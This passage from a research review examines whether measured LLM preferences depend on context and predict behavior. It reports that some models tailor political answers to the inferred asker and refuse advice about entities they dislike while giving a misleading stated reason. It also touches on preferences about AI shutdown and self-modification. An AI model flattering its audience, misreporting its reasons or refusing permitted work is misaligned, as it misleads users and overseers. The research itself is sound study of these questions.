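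One experiment used 50 outcomes, such as preventing a death in a given region, receiving a million dollars or stopping an AI system from being shut down. Each model compared every pair 20 times in each context, ten times in each order. The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a utility μ and a noise level σ:

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A has a utility of 2, B has a utility of 1 and both noise levels are 1, the model chooses A 76 percent of the time. As in the Rasch model, the zero point is arbitrary, so the researchers fixed the outcome "no change" at zero in every context.

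The overall ranking of outcomes was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Still, an outcome's rank changed by 2.5 places on average, and 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. In the school essay, Claude ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video blog and for none in the other contexts.

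Trhlik and colleagues also compared exchange rates, the ratio of one outcome's utility to another's. For the median pair, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. That figure probably overstates the effect of context, because noise alone would make the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest. Ratios also become unstable when the denominator is near zero. For example, a small drop in B's utility from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the ratio of A's utility to B's. For Mistral, 5 percent of the pairs shifted by a factor of more than 155, which looks like a result of this instability. Every utility is also measured from the outcome "no change", so a context that affects only how a model treats that outcome would alter every ratio.

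In a separate experiment, models chose between 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. The researchers used this experiment to compare context with other changes to the prompt, but only for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What changed | Tests with a significant difference | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Wording of the prompt | 3 of 30 | 10% |
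| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

Chance alone would make about 5 percent of the tests significant, so temperature had no detectable effect and rewording had little. Context clearly mattered more, but on the four subjective traits, the rankings of countries in different contexts had an average correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.985 between the two wordings across all six traits.

The researchers presented every pair in both orders and based their main test on the choices that were the same both times. This removes the effect of option order but doesn't measure it, so the study has no similar comparison for order. About 18 percent of Llama's choices changed when the order was reversed, though some of those changes come from random sampling.

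The context effect was more common when models didn't reason about their choice, with 41 of 60 tests significant, so long reasoning in the style of a Reddit post isn't the only cause. In the country rankings, models favored richer countries most, relative to their own averages, in the condition without a writing task, so that condition wasn't an average of the others.

A model writing a Reddit post may write what such a post would probably say, or what its readers want to hear. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in the model's preference from a change in its guess about what the user expects. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, changed the apparent audience directly. On 500 survey questions that divide American parties, six models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'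 70 to 77 percent of the time. That share fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85 and 93 percent when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

### Stated priorities and priorities inferred from decisions

The other task can also be asking the model to describe its own priorities. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about general principles and then gave them specific cases. For example, they asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then whether a self-driving car should swerve and hit one or two people to save five. The probability of following a principle differed between the general question and the cases by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

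Some of these differences don't show inconsistency. A case that kills two people may have a higher threshold than a case that kills one, so a model with a fixed position can accept one case and reject the other. In another example, the general question is whether *people* put looks before money when choosing a partner, and the specific question is whom the model would choose in the role of Peter or Kate. A model could answer both honestly and still count as inconsistent.

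Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, avoided much of this problem by comparing numbers that describe the same decision. Models had to diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, they estimated the probability p that the patient was ill. If missing an illness costs c_FN and a false alarm costs c_FP, a diagnosis has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_FP and ruling the illness out has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Leaving deferral aside, the model should therefore diagnose the illness when

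p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

A model that treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose the illness once its probability reaches 20 percent. The researchers inferred the weights the models give these two errors from their decisions, allowing for random error, and also asked the models to state them. The table shows how many decisions the inferred and stated weights each explain across four medical tasks.

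| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs inferred from decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |

The inferred costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, which any set of costs with a low cost for deferral will explain. But the gap for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning is too large to dismiss easily. The inferred costs also changed considerably, and the models deferred less, when the prompt included each model's own probability estimate.

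Models did better when they only had to name the most important reason for a choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four model families choose between drugs, policies or software with four attributes, such as safety and effectiveness. For each model, they fitted a logistic regression that gave every attribute a weight, then multiplied each weight by the difference between the two options on that attribute. They counted the attribute with the largest product in favor of the predicted option as the main reason.

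The regression correctly predicted 80.4 percent of new choices, and the attribute that the model named as its reason matched the one inferred from the regression in 61 percent of cases. When the regression predicts the wrong option, its main reason favors that option, so the model is unlikely to name that reason when explaining its actual choice. If the two never match in those cases, they match in about 76 percent of the cases that the regression predicted correctly. Some of the remaining mismatches may involve two attributes with almost equal influence.

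The answer options also affect the size of the gap between a model's stated priorities and those inferred from its choices. *Mind the Gap* ranked 16 values twice for each model, once from direct comparisons between values and once from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2 when every answer had to favor one side. Allowing neutral answers in the direct comparisons raised the correlation to about 0.7, probably because weak preferences no longer counted. Allowing them in the dilemmas too lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models, because few clear choices remained. A low correlation may therefore mean that a model has few firm priorities, rather than that it describes them wrongly.

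### Adding context to the statistical model

The simplest way to include a context in an item response model is to let it move every respondent by the same amount, δ:

log-odds of acceptance = a(θ + δ − b).

Suppose a model has a position of 0.5 and judges a document with a = 2 and b = 0.5. It accepts the document half the time. If writing a news article shifts every model's position by δ = −0.5, the probability that this model accepts the document falls to 27 percent. The models stay in the same order because the shift is the same for all of them, so one position per model is still enough as long as the researcher reports the context.

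To estimate δ, the researcher needs respondents or documents that link the contexts, because otherwise a shift in every position looks the same as a shift in every threshold. This problem arose in the US Senate in 2001, when James Jeffords left the Republican Party and control passed to the Democrats. No motion came to a vote both before and after the change. Earlier researchers had fitted a separate scale to each period and concluded that several senators had moved, including both party leaders. Lofland, Rodríguez and Moser (2016), in *Assessing differences in legislators' revealed preferences*, point out that separately fitted scales aren't directly comparable.

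Their model gives each senator either one position for both periods or two different positions, and estimates the probability of each. Senators who keep their position link the scales, and a one-dimensional scale needs at least two of them. The results suggested that changing party might alter a senator's position, but gave no evidence that gaining or losing the majority did. This approach can't detect a move that all senators share, because a change in the thresholds would explain the votes equally well. Researchers who study language models can avoid this problem by having the models judge the same documents in every context.

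A shared shift is often too simple. On the Political Compass, which Törnberg and Schimmel scored from −2 (left) to 2 (right), the claim to be a conservative Republican moved four of their models as follows:

| Model | No stated identity | Conservative Republican asking | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −1.07 | 0.47 | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −1.26 | 0.73 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.31 | 0.50 | 1.81 |
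| GPT-4o | −1.12 | −0.50 | 0.62 |

DeepSeek R1 started to the left of GPT-5 and ended to its right. Across the six models, those that leaned further left on the survey questions tended to shift further right (r = 0.80). Part of that correlation may be an artifact, because any error in the starting position also affects the calculated shift. But no single δ can reproduce the change in order between DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5, so the formula needs a separate shift for every model and context. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) does something similar by letting a legislator's position move on issues such as taxation or health. With fixed positions, a model of the 2009–2010 House correctly fitted 98 percent of all votes but only 80 percent of Ron Paul's.

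A change of context can also widen the gaps between respondents. *Explaining Differences in Voting Patterns Across Voting Domains Using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2023) cites evidence that the two American parties are further apart on procedural votes than on amendments and final votes. If every gap doubles, the respondents stay in the same order, but applying the same shift to all of them would describe the change badly.

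### When one position is no longer enough

Latent state-trait theory, which *Personas Are Not People* (2026) describes, splits behavior into a stable trait, a state that depends on the occasion, and error. In a study of language models, the trait would be a model's average position and the state would be its own departure from that average in a particular context, after removing any shift common to all models. The stable share is

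variance of the trait / (variance of the trait + variance of the state).

If the states are independent and equally variable in every context, this share equals the correlation between the models' true positions in two contexts. If positions are also normally distributed, a share of 0.8 means that two randomly chosen models keep their order from one context to another about 80 percent of the time. With a share of 0.3, that falls to about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance, so a ranking from one context would be nearly useless in another.

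An average can be stable even when the share is low. *Personas Are Not People* cites a study of Reddit users in which 72 to 74 percent of the variance in trait-related behavior lay within persons, including measurement noise. A single observation is therefore weak evidence of how a person usually behaves. But if each person's behavior were averaged over ten independent occasions, differences between persons would account for almost 80 percent of the variance in those averages. A researcher could likewise average a model's position over many contexts, though the result would depend on which contexts are included. An average over essays and Reddit posts may be a poor predictor of how the model screens grant applications.

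The shifts may not carry over to a new prompt. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the log-odds of an answer change when one attribute of an assigned persona changes, such as its tolerance of risk. The researchers estimated how much training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect in small open models. In all six pairs of trained and untrained models, estimates from one prompt predicted answers under a reworded prompt less well than new estimates did. When only the examples in the prompt changed, the old estimates still helped in four of the six pairs. The old and new estimates correlated at 0.97 or more before the researchers subtracted their common average, but at only 0.15 to 0.63 afterward. Two sets of context shifts can likewise look almost identical merely because most models move in the same direction.

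A researcher can test how much detail the formula needs by comparing the log-loss on held-out judgments of a model with one shift per context and a model with a separate shift for each respondent. If the separate shifts predict clearly better and the stable share is low, each context needs its own position, as with the AI models that changed sides between roles in the work of Aldahoul and colleagues, because a single value would hide the differences between contexts.

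Separate positions for each context aren't enough if the documents' relation to the scale also changes. Suppose that, in a news article, models that accept station cameras also tend to accept access to private messages, but in a school essay the two verdicts are unrelated. Moving the models along the scale can't reproduce that change, because the documents' discriminations differ between contexts. Measurement invariance then fails, and positions from the news article and the essay no longer measure the same thing.

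## Whether measured preferences predict what a system does

Barmettler's models leaned left on a questionnaire but not on referendum texts, even though both tasks asked for an opinion. The gap could be wider when a model is doing a job and hasn't been asked for its opinion. A police department choosing an assistant would want to know whether a model that approved many surveillance proposals will also help an officer get phone records without a warrant. Most studies of whether preferences predict behavior start from preferences between outcomes, such as which of two causes to fund, rather than from positions estimated from judgments on documents.

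### What a fair test needs

Suppose 40 models have judged 200 documents about policing, and their judgments place each model on a surveillance dimension. Before observing any behavior, the researcher writes down which models should comply with which requests, and how small a difference in compliance would count as a failed forecast. Each model then works as an assistant in a realistic copy of a police department's system, where some requests involve surveillance. Without a written forecast, the researcher could look through dozens of behaviors afterward and find one that fits the models' positions.

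The forecast also has to beat simple alternatives. A model that accepts most documents may comply with most requests, whatever they are about. Suppose position correlates at 0.5 with compliance, the overall acceptance rate correlates at 0.6 with compliance, and the two predictors correlate at 0.7. If we hold the acceptance rate constant, the correlation between position and compliance falls to

(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.14.

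The developer's name is another simple predictor, because all of one company's models may refuse the same requests. The models' positions on the value dimensions improve on that predictor only if they predict which of the company's models comply more often.

Blandfort and Pawar argue that earlier studies lacked a baseline made without querying the model under test, whether they found a link between stated preferences and behavior or a gap. In their data, a model's description of itself predicted its behavior with a correlation of 0.24, while other models' descriptions of themselves predicted it better, with a correlation of 0.35. A model's answers fitted its own behavior only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behavior.

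Outcomes also differed greatly in how much of their reliably measurable variation was specific to one model. The share ranged from about 0.04 for tests of capability to about 0.97 for tests of how agents apply policies. If all assistants handle a request alike, their positions on the value dimensions can't predict any differences.

Records of agents at work are one source of data on what a system does. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reduces such records to six factors, including how consistently an agent announces its next step. These factors mostly describe working style, so a study of surveillance would need its own measures, such as how often an agent opens personal files that the task doesn't require.

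Forty models is also a fairly small sample. If the models are unrelated, a correlation of 0.5 among them has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.7, and a researcher would need about 85 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

### Choices that resemble the measurement

Measured preferences best predict other choices of the same kind. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes in four domains. In three domains, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved among people of a given religion, people of a given country or animals of a given species. In the fourth, they were policy proposals. For each model and domain, the researchers fitted a utility to every outcome and used the utilities to predict choices held out of the fitting.

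The predictions were right 94.4 percent of the time on average, and at least 88.9 percent of the time for every model in every domain. Some of those choices were probably easy to predict, since the models prefer to save more lives. But average accuracy was still 92.1 percent for the policies, which didn't involve numbers of lives.

*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, describes the rankings as similar across models and mostly sensible. The models also ranked people from sub-Saharan Africa far above Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians. These biases would matter a great deal if they affected how the models treat people.

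In another forum post, *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, Tim Hua and colleagues (2026) studied a much broader set of values. They took 43,960 chat questions from an existing dataset, each pitting two of 3,302 values against each other, such as "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint". An automatic grader had scored how strongly each reply expressed the two values. For each model, they fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking, in which the log-odds that one value beats another equal the difference between their strengths. They also corrected for questions worded to favor one value.

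The rankings predicted held-out contests with 88.1 percent accuracy for Grok-4 and 85.6 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.4 percent for o4-mini. Guessing would give 50 percent. Each value appears in about 27 questions on average, so many individual ranks must be imprecise.

Hua and colleagues then tested the rankings in longer conversations, using four models and 20 pairs of values. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model questions another and scores its behavior. When a model's ranking put one value above another, its behavior in the conversations followed the same order more often than expected by chance. The rankings also predicted which of two models would lean further toward a value, but only for some pairs of models.

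This was a fairly easy test because the researchers chose models whose rankings had already predicted well and pairs with large expected differences. The descriptions that guided the questioning also drew on examples from the original dataset. GPT-4.1-mini did worse than the other models, probably because its preferences were weaker. Its gap between "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" was 1.73, which implies a win probability of 85 percent, while Grok-4's was 7.10, which implies 99.9 percent.

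Refusals were harder to predict. Rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's preferred values generally didn't make the model more willing to answer. Hua and colleagues suggest that training may instill something like fixed rules that override other values. If so, a dimension inferred from policy documents might be a poor predictor of refusals, even for a model with strong and stable preferences.

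Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found a closer link between preferences and behavior in advice about donations. They ranked 72 entities by the preferences of five leading models, and two separate methods gave very similar rankings. When simulated users asked where to donate, all five models tended to recommend the entities they preferred. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they liked less. Nobody had told the models to act on their preferences, but recommending one of two recipients is very similar to the choices used to produce the ranking.

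### Working for a preferred cause

A model might work harder to bring about outcomes it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with four writing tasks: essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Each model wrote two versions of every text, one for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the versions without seeing the outcomes.

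The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

| Version tested | Compared with | Share of decided contests won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong plea for effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class..." | "You are a skilled..." | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

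The preferred outcome gave no clear advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the plea for effort helped in 25. The 95 percent interval for the preferred outcome runs from 48.7 to 53.6 percent, so a small average effect remains possible. The plea also lengthened incident reports by about 66 words, compared with about 2 for the preferred outcome.

Slama and colleagues looked for a similar effect on accuracy. They told the models that completing a task would bring donations to a particular entity, then gave them BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no clear difference. In one of the two that did better, accuracy rose from 88.9 to 89.5 percent, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect in two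 models would count as weak evidence and an effect in four or more as strong evidence.

Refusals on BoolQ were also mixed. One model needed more attempts before it would answer on behalf of entities it liked less (rank correlation 0.69), while another showed the reverse pattern (−0.54). Models sometimes said that answering would be cheating, even though the pattern of refusals suggested they were refusing because of the entity, so a model's stated reason for refusing isn't reliable evidence of the cause.

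On longer tasks that required tools, Slama and colleagues found no effect of preference, but their test could have missed a small one. On 53 general assistant tasks, each model made 1,325 attempts for its five favorite entities and the same number for its five least favorite. If a model succeeded 80 percent of the time, the difference in success rate between the two groups would have a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points, more than twice the effect on BoolQ.

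### When motives compete

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, measured preferences one at a time and then observed choices in which several of them conflicted. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B took 15 tests, mostly standard ones from economics, such as dividing money with another person or giving up tokens to retire carbon permits. They also played three games against a scripted partner whose strategy the prompt disclosed:

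- In a public goods game, a contribution costs the player money but raises the two players' combined earnings.
- In a collective-risk game, both players may lose money if they contribute too little together.
- In a common-pool game, both draw on a shared stock that they can exhaust.

The researchers described the test answers and the game choices with the same formula:

value = m × [(1 − s) × own money + s × partner's money] − q × money gap + e × environmental outcome,

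where m, q and e are the weights on money, inequality and the environment, and s is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner. Suppose each contributed token leaves the player 0.6 tokens worse off and the partner 0.8 better off. If s = 0.5, a token adds 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1 to the bracket, so a player who cares only about money should contribute everything. If s = 0, a token subtracts 0.6 and the player should contribute nothing.

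On the tests, all three models valued their own and the partner's money about equally. In every game, s was close to zero. Concern for the environment was high on the tests but lower in the games, and almost zero in the common-pool game. Indifference to inequality did carry over, since q was near zero in both settings.

Abels and colleagues then used the test answers alone to predict each game's final round. In all three games, all three models earned more money than predicted. Environmental outcomes were often worse than predicted, though this varied between games.

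The tests were better at detecting differences that the researchers created by telling the models to adopt 23 sets of priorities, ranging from complete selfishness to complete altruism. Across these roles, altruism on the tests correlated strongly with altruism in the games for Gemma and Qwen, and inequality weights also corresponded closely. Environmental and money weights generally corresponded less closely. Ordinary assistants differ much less than these roles do, so the correlations are weak evidence that such tests could rank ordinary assistants.

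Behavior in one game often predicted behavior in another better than answers to questions about sharing did. Parameters fitted in one game usually predicted choices in the others at least as accurately as a calculation that used the assigned priorities and assumed perfect play. Answers and play may differ because a model in a game treats winning tokens as its task, while a question about sharing suggests that a generous answer is expected. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so their results can't show whether the wording caused the difference.

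### Predicting the effect of an instruction

Inferred preferences could also help forecast how a model will respond to a new prompt. Yamin and colleagues tested this with the weights they had inferred from models' medical decisions. Suppose a model's weights imply that it diagnoses an illness once the probability reaches 20 percent. If a researcher then prompts the model to weigh missed illnesses and false alarms equally, the threshold should rise to 50 percent. Leaving aside the option to defer, only decisions about patients whose probability of illness is between 20 and 50 percent should change. The researcher can then calculate how much those changes would reduce the total error under the new weights.

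Across models, medical tasks and requested weights, the predicted improvement had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement, which accounts for about 31 percent of the variation. This is moderate evidence that the inferred weights are useful outside the original prompt. Comparing the predictions with the size of the initial errors would make the evidence stronger, because a model that starts with large errors has more room to improve whatever its preferences are.

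Much of the remaining error came from models that only partly followed the instruction. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers used weights inferred from the decisions the models made after the new prompt. That calculation helps explain what happened, but it can't predict those decisions because it uses them as input.

The forecasts failed when the prompt supplied the patient's true probability of illness instead of new weights. Predicted and actual improvements correlated at −0.26. Adding the true probability changed the inferred weights, as adding a model's own estimate had, and accounting for this change raised the correlation to 0.75. A prompt meant to change only a model's beliefs can therefore also change the preferences its decisions imply.

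### Conversations with real users

Aldahoul and colleagues compared the political positions they had measured with behavior closer to everyday use. They took 1,019 of people's political conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and put the users' questions to five other models. Three AI judges classified each reply as liberal, conservative or neutral, and 883 conversations had valid verdicts from all three.

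| Model | Neutral | Liberal minus conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 64% | +23.5 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | +18.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80% | +14.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79% | +12.5 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66% | +7.1 points |
| Original GPT replies | 81% | +6.3 points |

Every model leaned liberal, as in the survey. But assuming that all assistants lean somewhat liberal would have given the same prediction without any measurement. The researchers say the agreement doesn't hold issue by issue, and six sets of replies are too few to test whether the survey ranks the models correctly. The judges agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.38. All three came from companies whose models they were judging, although the paper describes them as coming from other laboratories.

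A separate experiment tested whether measured positions predict a model's influence on people. In it, 1,523 American adults considered four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For some topics, they talked with a model for three minutes before saying whether they supported the proposal. Aldahoul and colleagues chose models that had taken relatively liberal or conservative positions on the topic in the survey. They told some of these models to argue the side matching their measured position, and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

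Across conversations where the model was told to argue a side and conversations where it was not, people moved an average of 3.5 percentage points toward the model's measured position. The models told to argue a side produced this shift. Steering added 10.6 points compared with unsteered conversations, where the estimated shift was −0.2 points (odds ratio 0.98, 95 percent interval 0.82 to 1.17). That interval rules out an odds ratio of about 1.56, the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance they would consider meaningful.

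The instruction determined which side a steered model argued, and a model with the opposite measured position might have been just as persuasive. The 3.5-point average is therefore not evidence that a measured position predicts influence. To test whether it does, researchers would have to tell some models to argue against their measured positions.

Unsteered models may have had no effect because their positions rarely showed in a short conversation, or because people noticed the positions and weren't persuaded. The first explanation has some support, since 50 percent of unsteered conversations ended on the side of the model's measured position, compared with 60 percent of steered ones.

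This experiment also shows why it helps to repeat a test on new data. In a pilot, people seemed to be swayed more when a model argued against their own party, but in the new sample they were swayed less.

### Does weak prediction refute the measured values?

The case for refutation is strongest if "value" means a disposition that causes behavior. A person who cared about saving a thousand lives would normally try harder when those lives depended on the result, but Zhou and Ackerman's models did not write better in that situation. The researchers conclude that choice experiments aren't finding desires that motivate the models, and that disturbing preferences found this way are not necessarily a safety concern. If an inferred value affects only answers to questions like the ones used to infer it, calling it a "value" seems to add little to a summary of those answers.

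But a value could affect behavior without making a system work harder for a reward. An assistant might put the same effort into every essay and still favor some causes when it decides which grant applications to accept, so a null result for effort would not show that it is safe to use for screening grants. The donation study found a link between values and choices, which is more relevant to judgments of documents than a link with effort.

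Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effects of preferences on performance. Helpfulness training may suppress models' preferences during tasks, in which case the preferences could reappear when instructions are ambiguous. Alternatively, the preferences may be shallow associations learned from text that influence little besides similar choices. They suggest comparing models with different amounts of helpfulness training to distinguish these explanations.

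Random error in the outcome measures can also hide a relationship between measured values and behavior, because it limits how high the correlation can be. If positions have a reliability of 0.8 and the measure of behavior has a reliability of 0.3, even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of √(0.8 × 0.3) = 0.49. Such noise may explain some null results, including those on the longer tasks in the donation study. It is a poor explanation for the result of the writing experiment, because the same judges readily detected the effect of a plea for effort.

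The incentives may also have been too weak. A model may not treat a sponsor's promise in a prompt as real, especially if it recognizes the situation as a test. Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that larger differences in utility led to larger differences in quality, but all their promises were equally hypothetical. Harmful causes did lower the quality of the writing, so the models weren't ignoring the consequences altogether. The researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so values instilled deliberately may have more effect on behavior than preferences that emerge by accident. However, some of the weaker texts could be partial refusals that the filters missed.

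Limited planning could also keep a model from acting on its preferences. To write better for a preferred cause, a model has to connect the quality of its text with winning, and winning with the sponsor's payment. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models moving through simple grid worlds often represented their situation and the value of different actions more reliably than their behavior reflected. A model may therefore represent which action is better without taking it, though the study doesn't identify the cause of each failure.

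Planning is a weaker explanation for the two main negative results. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't make preferred outcomes more effective. In the final round of the games, the models had no later moves to plan for, and they still took more money for themselves than the tests predicted.

Researchers could use these replies to excuse almost any failure if they chose among them after seeing the results. They should therefore specify before the experiment which behaviors they expect the value to affect, and include a change known to affect those behaviors, such as the plea for effort.
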